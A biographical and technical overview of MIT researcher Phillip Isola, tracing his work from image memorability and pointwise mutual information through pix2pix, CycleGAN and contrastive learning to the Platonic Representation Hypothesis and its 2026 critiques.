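# Phillip Isola: career, research and public views

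## Yale and the MIT doctorate, to 2015

Phillip Isola is an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a member of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He works on computer vision and machine learning, and helped create early programs that turn one kind of image into another. He also co-authored the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that AI models trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

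### Education

Isola earned his first degree, in computer science, from Yale in 2008, but his first research was in psychology. According to *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile by his department, MIT EECS, he dabbled until he found cognitive science, joined the psychologist Brian Scholl's lab in his first year and stayed until he graduated.

One paper from that lab already touches on the theme of his doctorate. People who watch a stream of shapes learn its regularities, even without meaning to. In *Multidimensional visual statistical learning*, Turk-Browne, Isola and colleagues (2008) tested what people learn when the shapes also have colors. When each shape always came in the same color, volunteers later recognized sequences of colored shapes, but not sequences of shapes without the color differences or of color patches alone. When the experimenters made the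 pairing less consistent, volunteers learned shape and color separately. Features that vary together may therefore help define what counts as one object.

After Yale, Isola spent a year with childhood friends at an independent video game company, then entered MIT's doctoral program in brain and cognitive sciences. His advisor was Edward (Ted) Adelson, a professor of vision science. Adelson's lab is part of the MIT Perceptual Science Group, which studies human and machine vision together, and belongs to both that department and CSAIL. Isola also worked often with Aude Oliva, who mentored him when he was starting out.

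Isola told MIT EECS that he learned from Adelson to focus on fundamental principles rather than chase benchmarks, the standard tests engineers use to rank their systems. He still loved the questions of cognitive science, but gradually moved toward computer science because he thought he could get further with some of them "from a purely computational perspective".

### What makes an image memorable

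Before his thesis work, Isola studied memory with Oliva and the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba. In *What makes an image memorable?* (2011), Isola, Xiao and colleagues asked whether some photographs are memorable to everyone, even when they show no friends or famous monuments.

They measured this with an online game. Players watched a stream of photographs, one second each with a 1.4-second gap, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw an exact repeat. The stream included 2,222 target images, each repeated once, about a hundred pictures or some four minutes later. Another 8,220 images were filler, and a few of these repeated quickly to catch players who had stopped paying attention. In all, 665 people played. An image's memorability score is the percentage of players who caught its repeat. The average was 67.5%, against a false alarm rate of 10.7%.

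The main result was that people tended to remember the same images. The researchers split the players at random into two halves and ranked the images by each half's scores. Over 25 splits, the rank correlation averaged 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The 100 images that one half remembered best scored 93% with that half and 85% with the other. Some drop is expected, since a few images make any top 100 by luck. *What makes a photograph memorable?*, a later paper by Isola, Xiao and colleagues, reported that memorability also remains stable across delays.

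People, interiors and human-scale objects raised an image's memorability score, while wide vistas and natural scenes lowered it. Simple properties explained very little. A predictor given only the number of objects in an image reached a correlation of just 0.05 with the measured scores. One given the names of the objects and the type of scene reached 0.50, and one that used the image alone, with no human labels, reached 0.46. In further experiments with the same images, aesthetic photographs were forgettable on average, perhaps because so many of them were landscapes.

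Near the end of the doctorate, Isola and his co-authors modeled how unlikely an image is given the other images around it. The model predicted which images people would remember and how an image's memorability score would change when it was shown among different images. This suggested that what people remember depends on the statistics of their surroundings, and the thesis makes a similar argument about what people see.

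### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Perceptual grouping is the psychologists' term for how people see a zebra or a tree in an image that reaches the eye as a mass of colored points. The Gestalt school of the early twentieth century described it with a set of rules, mostly about similarity: things that look alike, lie close together or move together belong together. Isola (2015) proposed instead a single rule, that two things belong together if they co-occur, meaning that they appear near each other in space or time, much more often than chance would predict. The proposal was the subject of his doctoral thesis, *The Discovery of Perceptual Structure from Visual Co-occurrences in Space and Time*, which he submitted that September.

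The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who wrote of "suspicious coincidences". If a streetlight flickers as a crow flies past, nobody looks for a connection, because both events are common. If hundreds of bats fill the midday sky just as an eclipse begins, the two rare events very likely have something to do with each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts a number on the suspicion. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things co-occur than they would if they were independent:

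PMI(A, B) = log [ P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

Suppose an image contains two types of small patch, each making up 10% of all patches. If the two types were placed independently, they would appear together in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of neighboring pairs. Suppose they appear together in 4%. The ratio is 4, so the PMI, using logarithms to base 2, is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Seeing one type raises the chance that its neighbor is the other type from 10% to 40%. The PMI would be zero at 1% and negative below that, reaching minus infinity if the two types were never neighbors. A negative value is a reason to put two things in separate groups.

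### Finding the edges of objects, 2014

*Crisp Boundary Detection Using Pointwise Mutual Information*, a 2014 paper by Isola, Zoran and colleagues that became the first half of the thesis, uses a photograph of a zebra on grass to show why counting which colors sit side by side is not enough. Most of the pixels are green, so black appears next to green more often than next to white, even though black and green meet at the animal's outline and black and white meet inside its coat. PMI corrects for this by dividing by how common each color is, which makes the association between black and white the stronger one.

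The method analyzes each picture separately. It samples 10,000 pairs of nearby pixels, most of them within four pixels of each other, and estimates how often each combination of colors occurs. It then uses these estimates to compute a PMI score for pairs of pixels up to five pixels apart. A standard procedure called spectral clustering divides the picture so that pixels with high scores stay together. The fullest version also uses how much the color varies in a tiny window around each pixel.

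Isola tested the method on a Berkeley collection of 200 photographs in which people had drawn the outlines. It scored 0.74 on a measure that rewards finding true outlines and penalizes false ones, matching the best earlier detectors, including one that had learned from human drawings. The usual scoring rules accept an outline up to 4.3 pixels out of place. As Isola tightened that limit, the new method outscored the others because it placed outlines more precisely. It was slow, taking around 15 minutes per image for the sharpest results.

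Plain PMI scored 0.70. The method reached 0.74 only with a variant that raises P(A, B) to the power 1.25, a value found by tuning. Isola conceded that he did not know why the variant worked better.

The statistics also had to come from the picture itself. Across a whole collection of photographs, adjacent dark and light areas usually belong to different objects, so PMI computed from the collection groups only similar colors. This is close to what edge detectors from the 1960s already did, and it separates the zebra's black stripes from its white ones. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Computer Science Colloquium* (2017) reports a later talk in which Isola still used the zebra to explain the point and wanted a measure "adaptive to each image it is applied to".

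### Learning visual groups, 2015

Counting is feasible for colors because a color is only three numbers. A gray patch eight pixels on a side is 64 numbers, which makes it very hard to estimate directly how often each pair of patches occurs. In *Learning Visual Groups from Co-occurrences in Space and Time*, Isola, Zoran and colleagues (2015) replaced the estimate with a guessing task for a neural network.

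A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training uses examples to adjust those numbers so that the network's answers improve. While computing an answer, the network turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. People usually have to label the training examples first, but here the training was self-supervised, meaning that the task came from the data itself. When a computer cuts two patches out of a photograph, their original positions determine whether they were neighbors, so nobody has to label them.

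The procedure for patches runs as follows:

1. Collect 500,000 pairs of round patches, 17 pixels across. In half of the pairs the patches are neighbors in a photograph, and in the other half they come from random places across the whole collection.
2. Feed each pair to a network with two identical branches. Each branch turns one patch into a representation, and further layers compare the two and output the probability that the patches were neighbors.
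3. Average the outputs for both orders of the pair, since the order should not matter. This average is the grouping score.
4. In a new image, link patches that lie near each other, give each link the strength of its score, and let spectral clustering cut the web of links into groups.

An ideal network's output is PMI on a different scale, and it rises steadily with PMI. In the earlier example, that combination of patches occurs in 4% of real neighbors and 1% of random pairs. In a training set with equal numbers of both, four out of five pairs with that combination are real neighbors, so the network would output 0.8. For a combination that occurs at the rate of chance, it would output 0.5. The thesis requires that neither patch alone reveal the answer. If the task were to guess whether both patches came from the bottom half of a photograph, one patch of blue sky would be enough to answer no.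 Being neighbors is a safer choice, because one patch gives almost no information about whether an unseen one lies beside it.

Isola and colleagues also used this method on film frames and tourist photographs, with 500,000 pairs for each. Frames from 96 popular films counted as neighbors if they were three to ten seconds apart, and tourist photographs if they were taken within 11 meters of each other. The researchers then tested whether a network trained only to spot neighbors could also predict what people would group together. They compared it with simple measures, including the color histogram, which compares how much of each color two images contain, and HOG, which compares the directions of their edges. The scores are average precision, which reaches 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one.

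| Test | Network | Color histogram | HOG (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches: same object? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Two frames: same film chapter? | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Two photos: same place category? | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A network of the same kind trained directly on human object labels scored 0.85 on patches, so training without those labels came fairly close. But the color histogram did just as well as the network without labels, and it needed no training. The film result is modest, since half of the test pairs shared a chapter and guessing would give about 0.5. However, DVD chapters are a rough measure of scenes, since some contain several. When the researchers used the scores to find the boundaries between scenes, the color histogram again did about as well as the network. They write that HOG equals the network on photographs, but in their table HOG scores 0.75 and the network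 0.79. The remark is probably left over from an earlier, smaller run in the thesis, where both scored 0.76.

The researchers also tested what the networks had learned by altering one member of each pair. Removing the color cut the patch network's average output from 0.82 to 0.38, while rotating the patch by 90 degrees didn't change it. The network had largely learned to compare colors, which would explain the tie. The photo network was more sensitive to rotation than to the loss of color. That makes sense for tourist pictures, because season and lighting change the colors of a place but not its layout. The better argument for the method is therefore its generality, since color works for patches and edges work for photographs, and the same procedure found a suitable cue in each case without anyone choosing it.

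The groups were also useful for locating objects. With up to about 100 guesses per image, the method came close to recent systems that had learned from labeled images. When it sorted outdoor photographs into eight clusters, 59% of the photos matched the main category of their cluster.

In 2015, other researchers were using similar label-free tasks to train general-purpose representations for use in other programs. Isola and his co-authors wanted to find the groups, and learned a representation only as a step toward that. Representations became the main object of study in his later work, first through contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. He then studied them in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which uses PMI again.

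## Berkeley, OpenAI and the first years on the MIT faculty, 2015 to 2023

After his doctorate, Isola spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, where, according to his MIT page, he worked with the computer vision professor Alexei (Alyosha) Efros. He wanted to broaden his perspective in a lab that did only computer science, and he told MIT EECS that his work became "a lot more impactful" because he learned to balance abstract principles of intelligence with concrete benchmarks. The Berkeley papers fit that description, since they propose general methods and also report how often people mistake the results for real photographs.

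### Colorization, 2016

In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros trained a network to color black-and-white photographs. Training data was easy to produce, because a computer can strip the color from any photograph and keep it as the answer. But many objects can be more than one color. An apple may be red, green or yellow, and a network trained to minimize its average distance from the true color will predict something grayish in between. The new network instead gave a probability to each of 313 colors, and its training put extra weight on rare ones.

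People who saw a real photograph beside its recolored version mistook the real one for the fake in 32% of trials. Perfect colorization would fool them in 50% of trials, and the same network trained to minimize color distance fooled them in 21%. Colorization also worked as self-supervised learning, since the network's representations were useful for recognizing objects.

### pix2pix, 2016

A loss function is the formula that scores a network's errors during training. The colorization network needed one designed for color. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) wanted a single method that would also turn sketches into photographs, maps into aerial views and day into night, without a new loss function for each task. They released it as a program called pix2pix.

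It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator makes images. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, and training alternates between the two. In pix2pix the discriminator also receives the input image, so it can learn to reject a realistic shoe that doesn't match the sketch. This makes the GAN "conditional". Write x for the input image, y for the real output, z for random noise, G for the generator and D for the discriminator's probability. The adversarial loss is then

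L_cGAN(G, D) = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

where E is an average over the training examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the loss is about −0.21. If the generated images become so good that it gives 0.5 to everything, the loss falls to about −1.39.

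The researchers added a simpler loss, the absolute difference between the generated pixels and the real ones:

L_L1(G) = E[‖y − G(x, z)‖₁]

The full objective combines them, with λ set to 100:

G* = arg min_G max_D L_cGAN(G, D) + λ L_L1(G)

The pixel loss gets the layout and broad colors right but blurs whatever is uncertain, for the same reason that it turns apples gray. The adversarial loss adds sharp detail, because a blurry image is easy to recognize as fake. Sharpness is a local property, so the discriminator, which the researchers called a PatchGAN, only has to examine small patches. It classifies each 70 × 70 patch of a 256 × 256 image as real or fake and averages the results. Shortcuts between the generator's early and late layers carry details such as the position of edges straight through to the output.

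For an automatic test, the researchers generated street scenes from maps that marked each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A recognition program trained on real photographs then labeled each pixel of the generated scenes, and the score was the share of labels that matched the original maps.

| Training loss | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel loss only | 0.42 |
| Adversarial loss only, discriminator not given the input | 0.22 |
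| Adversarial loss only, discriminator given the input | 0.57 |
| Both losses, discriminator not given the input | 0.64 |
| Both losses, discriminator given the input (pix2pix) | 0.66 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 |

Without the pixel loss, and with a discriminator that did not receive the input, the generator produced nearly the same street every time. With the pixel loss, giving the discriminator the input raised the score by only 0.02. The conditional discriminator, which gives the paper its title, therefore mattered less than the combination of the two losses. Patch size mattered more, with the model scoring 0.39 when the discriminator judged single pixels, 0.42 when it judged the whole image, 0.65 with patches 16 pixels wide and 0.66 with the standard 70.

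In the human tests, online workers saw a real and a generated image for one second each and had to identify the fake. Aerial photographs made from maps passed as real on 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.8% when the model was trained with the pixel loss alone. Maps made from photographs passed on only 6.1%, not significantly better than with the pixel loss. The researchers suggest that small errors stand out more among the straight lines of a map. On colorization, pix2pix fooled workers on 22.5% of trials, while the specialized 2016 method fooled them on 27.8% in the same experiment.

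The adversarial loss did not help when the task had one right answer. For labeling the objects in a street photograph, the pixel loss alone scored 0.86 and the two losses together scored 0.83, and the adversarial loss added small objects that were not there. The method also gave nearly the same output each time for a given input, even when many outputs were plausible, because the generator learned to ignore the noise.

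pix2pix was easy to use, which helped it spread. A training set of 400 building facades gave decent results after less than two hours on one graphics card. Artists and programmers soon adapted the code, and the programmer Christopher Hesse's version for turning line drawings into cats became especially popular.

### CycleGAN, 2017

pix2pix learns from pairs of images, such as a map and an aerial photograph of the same place. For many tasks no such pairs exist. Nobody can photograph the scene that Monet was painting, or the same horse as a zebra. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, replaced the pairs with two separate collections, for example 939 pictures of horses and 1,177 of zebras. Isola was a co-author, and the method became known as CycleGAN.

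A discriminator can check whether an output looks like a zebra, but without pairs it can't check whether it is the right zebra. A generator could turn each horse into some unrelated zebra, or all of them into the same one, and still produce realistic pictures. The researchers therefore trained a second generator to translate back, and required the round trip to return the original image. They compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back again. If G turns horses (x) into zebras (y) and F turns zebras into horses, the cycle-consistency loss is

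L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The full loss is the sum of an adversarial loss for each direction and 10 times this term. Yi and colleagues independently published a similar objective at the same conference.

In the human test, participants judged CycleGAN's aerial photographs to be real in 26.8% of trials and its maps in 23.2%. None of the four other unpaired methods exceeded 2.6%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for pix2pix, because the images and participants differed. On the same automatic test of street scenes, CycleGAN scored 0.52 and pix2pix 0.71, so training without paired images clearly lowered the score.

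That test counts pixels, so large areas such as road dominate the score. By that measure the cycle loss added almost nothing, since the adversarial losses alone scored 0.51. When the researchers gave every type of object equal weight, the cycle loss raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17. In the reverse task, labeling photographs, it raised the score from 0.11 to 0.22. Without the cycle loss, the generator for that task produced the same label map for every photograph.

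CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. Checking that an image could be translated back to the original did not catch this error, because a consistent swap is reversible. The method was good at changing color and texture but poor at changing shape, and it barely altered dogs when used to turn them into cats. It also failed on a picture of a man riding a horse, since the training pictures of horses and zebras had no riders.

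### Cycle consistency after GANs

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs such as pix2pix and CycleGAN for most image generation. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears, usually guided by a written description. Isola's group has still reused CycleGAN's round-trip translation for a different purpose.

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used it to judge image captions. Developers often improve captioning models by paying people to say which of two captions is better. The new method replaces those people with a cycle:

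1. Eleven captioning models each describe the same photograph.
2. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, draws a new picture from each caption.
3. DreamSim, a program that models how similar two images look to people, compares each new picture with the original.
4. For any two captions, the one with the closer picture counts as the better.

The group did the same in reverse for image generators, turning a description into a picture and back into text. This gave 866,000 comparisons in all. A smaller model then learned to predict the winners directly from the image and text, which is much faster than running the whole cycle.

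On a test of detailed captions, this model agreed with the reference ranking 60.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best of three models trained on human preferences. The reference scores came from other AI models, however. When people rated generated images, the new model agreed with them 55.5% of the time, slightly less than the three human-trained models at 56% to 57%. The cleanest comparison kept the architecture and images of one human-trained model and replaced only its labels with labels from the cycle. Agreement fell slightly on both tests, from 50.7% to 50.0% on captions and from 56.7% to 54.6% on images. Cycle labels are thus a cheap substitute for human ones, and the large gain on captions probably came more from the longer, more detailed texts in the new dataset.

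The signal is also noisy. On their project page, Bahng and colleagues rank eleven captions for a photograph of a snowy town square, and "A snowy street with people walking" comes fourth, ahead of seven far more detailed descriptions. An error by the image generator can make a good caption lose to a worse one. The cycle also ignores style and beauty, since it measures how much information survives.

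### The OpenAI year, 2017 to 2018

Isola accepted a faculty position at MIT after Berkeley but deferred it for a year to be a visiting research scientist at OpenAI, which was still small. "It was a nonprofit, and I liked the idealistic mission at that time," he told MIT EECS. He also wanted to learn about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he thought OpenAI was very good at it. He enjoyed the scientific freedom, but after a year he was ready to start his own group.

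According to *Phillip Isola*, a biography from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, he held the Berkeley post for two years. Counting from his thesis of September 2015, that puts his year at OpenAI at about 2017 to 2018 and his start at MIT in 2018.

The paper most clearly tied to that year is *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, February 2018), which lists Isola under OpenAI, Berkeley and MIT. Like pix2pix, it replaces a hand-designed loss function with a learned one. In an inner loop, an agent learns a task from scratch by minimizing the current loss function. An outer loop makes many random changes to the loss function, trains agents with each version, and shifts the loss function toward the versions whose agents earned the most reward.

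The researchers tested it on simulated robots, including hoppers whose gravity, friction and body mass varied from one task to the next. Agents trained with the learned loss improved faster than agents trained with a standard method, and the loss also worked on some tasks outside the range it had evolved on. On most tasks the learned loss did not receive the rewards as an input, so any signal of progress had to come from the rest of the agent's experience. The method required heavy computation, because testing each new loss function meant training an agent from the beginning.

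The other project that began at OpenAI was Neural MMO, a simulated world modeled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) says the research was part of an internship there. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) says Isola advised the project at OpenAI and again after it moved to MIT. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, January 2020) lists him only at MIT.

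Agents in this world need food and water to survive and can attack each other. Their only reward is one point for each time step they stay alive. The researchers trained groups in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put the groups together. Agents from more crowded worlds consistently lived longer. Crowded worlds also had more species, meaning sets of agents that share one network, so either or both could explain the result. Further experiments on a single fixed map separated the two effects. More agents led to wider exploration, and more species led each species to settle in its own region. On varied maps the effect on exploration was much weaker, because even small populations explored well.

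### Contrastive learning, 2020

At MIT, Isola returned to research on representations. By 2020, contrastive learning had become one of the most successful ways to learn representations without labels, but researchers disagreed about why it worked. The method trains a network, called an encoder, to produce similar representations for "positive pairs", such as two crops from one photograph or two neighboring sentences in a book, and dissimilar representations for random inputs.

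Contrastive learning also relies on co-occurrence, as Isola's 2015 work on visual groups did. The 2015 network used extra layers to compare two representations, while contrastive learning uses a simple measure of closeness, so the representations themselves have to contain the useful information.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explained the method with two measures. Most contrastive methods scale every representation to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere, usually one with many dimensions. Alignment measures how close the two members of a positive pair lie. Uniformity measures how evenly all the representations spread over the sphere. If f(x) is the representation of x, the two losses are

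L_align = E[‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α], where x and y are a positive pair

L_uniform = log E[e^(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)], where x and y are independent random inputs

Lower is better for both, and typical settings are α = 2 and t = 2.

Alignment alone does not make an encoder useful. Suppose the data consist of crops from two photographs, one of a cat and one of a car, in equal numbers. An encoder that sends every crop to the same point has a perfect alignment loss of 0, since the two crops in each pair coincide, but it is useless because its output is the same for the cat and the car. Its uniformity loss is log(1) = 0, the worst possible value. If the encoder instead sends all cat crops to one point and all car crops to the opposite side of the sphere, a distance of 2, alignment is still perfect. Two random crops come from different photographs half of the time, so the average inside the logarithm falls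 to about 0.5 and the uniformity loss to about −0.69.

Wang and Isola proved that the usual contrastive loss combines these two aims. As the number of random comparisons for each pair grows toward infinity, the loss splits into two terms, apart from a quantity that depends only on that number. Perfect alignment minimizes one term, and a perfectly even spread, if an encoder can achieve it, minimizes the other. No encoder can do both perfectly with a finite set of images, so training results in a compromise.

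To test whether the measures matter, they trained 306 encoders with different losses and settings on STL-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The encoders that were best for classifying images scored well on both measures. When alignment had far more weight than uniformity, the encoder did collapse to a single point. The researchers also took one poorly tuned encoder and trained it further. Improving only alignment or only uniformity made its classifications worse, while improving both made them better. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across encoders, because the researchers changed the measures themselves.

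They then trained encoders on the two measures alone, without the contrastive loss. The table shows the classification accuracy of the best encoder of each type, except that the contrastive figure for the full ImageNet dataset is an average of five runs.

| Test | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
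| ImageNet, full | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Movie reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Customer reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Wang and Isola describe the new losses as comparable to or better than the contrastive loss. That holds for images, where the gains were mostly small, but on text the contrastive loss scored about three to four percentage points higher. The two measures still explain much of what contrastive learning does.

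By 2023 Isola was also combining representation learning with image generation. In *StableRep*, he and his co-authors trained representations on synthetic images from text-to-image models.

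## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its tests, 2024 to 2026

Researchers had noticed for years that separately trained networks often end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), on which Isola was one of four equal authors, turned these findings into a general claim. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, tasks and modalities, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either would recover more and more of the same world behind them.

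The hypothesis is that models are becoming more alike and that what they increasingly share is a model of the world. Most of the experiments measure only how similar the models are. The support for the second claim is mainly a mathematical argument about pointwise mutual information (PMI).

### Kernels and shared neighbors

Nobody can compare two representations number by number. One network may turn a photograph into 768 numbers and another into 4,096, and the positions in the two lists have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues compare similarities instead. A kernel is the table of similarities that a representation assigns to every pair of inputs. If f(x) is the representation of x, the entries are

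K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Representational alignment is the degree to which two models' kernels agree. It has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.

To measure it, the researchers find each input's k nearest neighbors under model A and under model B, and count the overlap:

score(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

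Suppose k is 10 and the input is a photograph of a beach. If 3 of its 10 nearest neighbors are the same under both models, the photograph scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all inputs. Two models with identical neighbors for every input would score 1, and with about a thousand inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions. A photograph and a caption count as the same neighbor if they come from the same pair.

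They first used an older score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table at once, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts how models compare unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason, but they chose the new score after seeing the old one's results, and much of the later dispute is about this choice.

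### The two experiments of 2024

In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. Models that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other, while the weak models differed in many ways. The models were less varied than one might expect from a sample of 78, because 49 of them shared one small architecture and the alignment-and-uniformity loss from Isola's 2020 work. Those 49 differed in their training images, many of which were synthetic.

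The second experiment was more surprising because it compared models with no modality in common. It used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, three families of language models and several kinds of vision model, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, aligned best, as expected.

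### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks a model must do. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for judging distance, reading signs and recognizing faces. The second is size, since a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. The third is a bias toward simplicity. A large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones.

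These are plausible, but *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) found little sign of the first two in 162 vision models. The study broke each model's similarities down into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Differences in size, performance, training data, objective and architecture did not explain which dimensions were universal. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what an image shows.

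Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex, which fits the 2024 paper's suggestion that brains are part of the same convergence. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault is skeptical. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), he writes that networks account for only about half of the variance in high-level visual cortex, and that their scores have barely changed in ten years of larger models and datasets.

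### The PMI argument

What would the shared representation contain? Huh and colleagues answer with the measure from Isola's thesis. They imagine a world made of separate events. Each event produces exactly one image and one piece of text, and no two events produce the same one. A contrastive learner sees pairs of images and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. If the world is smooth enough for a representation to do this perfectly, the best one satisfies

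⟨f(x_a), f(x_b)⟩ = PMI(x_a, x_b) + c

where c is a constant. Isola's 2015 network had learned PMI in a similar way.

The step to other modalities is short. Since every image stands for exactly one event, two images co-occur exactly as often as their events do, and the same holds for the two texts:

PMI(image a, image b) = PMI(event a, event b) = PMI(text a, text b)

If lightning and thunder occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 2 bits, whether a model learns about them from recordings or from sentences. Two models trained on separate data therefore end up with the same kernel, up to a constant.

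The researchers tried this on colors. They computed PMI for pixel colors within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and took from language models the distances between 20 color words. Both gave roughly the layout that people perceive, with similar colors close together.

The argument covers only certain contrastive learners in a highly idealized world, and Huh and colleagues call it one candidate among others. Real images and texts do not carry the same information. A reviewer asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and Huh and colleagues concede that models with access to different information cannot end up with identical representations. They also expect that models built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and note that robotics showed no comparable trend. Researchers' shared habits and hardware might also explain some of the similarity.

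### Low scores and thin captions

The highest alignment between a vision model and a language model in the main experiment was 0.16, which is far above chance but means that the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbors on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

Some of the gap comes from the text. When long image descriptions were summarized to different lengths, the longer summaries aligned better with the images. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) then showed that a language model can supply some of the missing detail itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung asked text-only models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption describes, let them write 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and averaged their internal states as they wrote. Asking the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to imagine seeing moved its kernel closer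 to DINOv2's and away from an audio model's, and asking it to imagine hearing did the reverse.

Removing the sensory words from the generated text lowered the alignment. Adding random visual words to captions also lowered it, so the details have to suit the scene. When a model answered questions about images from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing them gave a small practical gain, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

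### Calibrating the scores

In 2026, several groups tested whether the trend was real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. Their representations are longer, which raises some scores even for unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers, so picking the best-matching pair of layers gives more chances of a lucky match.

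Their remedy was to measure luck directly:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, as in the original experiment.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed as the new zero, and rescale so that a perfect score remains 1.

For example, if the real score were 0.16 and the threshold 0.02, the calibrated score would be (0.16 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.14.

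Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbors. They concluded that models agree on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say it refines the original hypothesis and does not refute it. The 2024 paper's main results survived the correction because they relied on shared neighbors.

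*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that comparing CKA with the neighbor score mixed up two differences. CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on exact similarities, while the neighbor score covers only nearby items and ignores exact similarities. The paper added a score that covers the whole dataset without requiring distances to match. For each model, it connects all items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, agreement on these links also generally rose with model capacity. It weakened when distances had to match, both among neighbors and across the dataset. This suggests that models converge much more on which things are related than on how far apart they are.

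### Larger and less tidy data

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) posed a more serious challenge to the hypothesis. Its co-authors include Alexei Efros, Isola's mentor at Berkeley. In an interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Efros said of Isola and his co-authors, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about".

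Their main objection is that the set of 1,024 Wikipedia images is too small. In a set that size, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. With millions of images, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for the neighbors of the same 1,024 items in larger collections. With ten neighbors, the alignment between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. It was still far above chance, but models that shared a representation would agree at any size. Pairs of models from the same modality lost at most half of their agreement as the collection grew to a million, so a larger collection does not by itself make the score collapse. When the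 comparison always used the nearest 1% of the collection, the alignment between images and text held steady. The 2024 experiment had also used about 1%, or ten neighbors out of about a thousand. It had therefore measured agreement on broad categories, and the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration was of the same kind.

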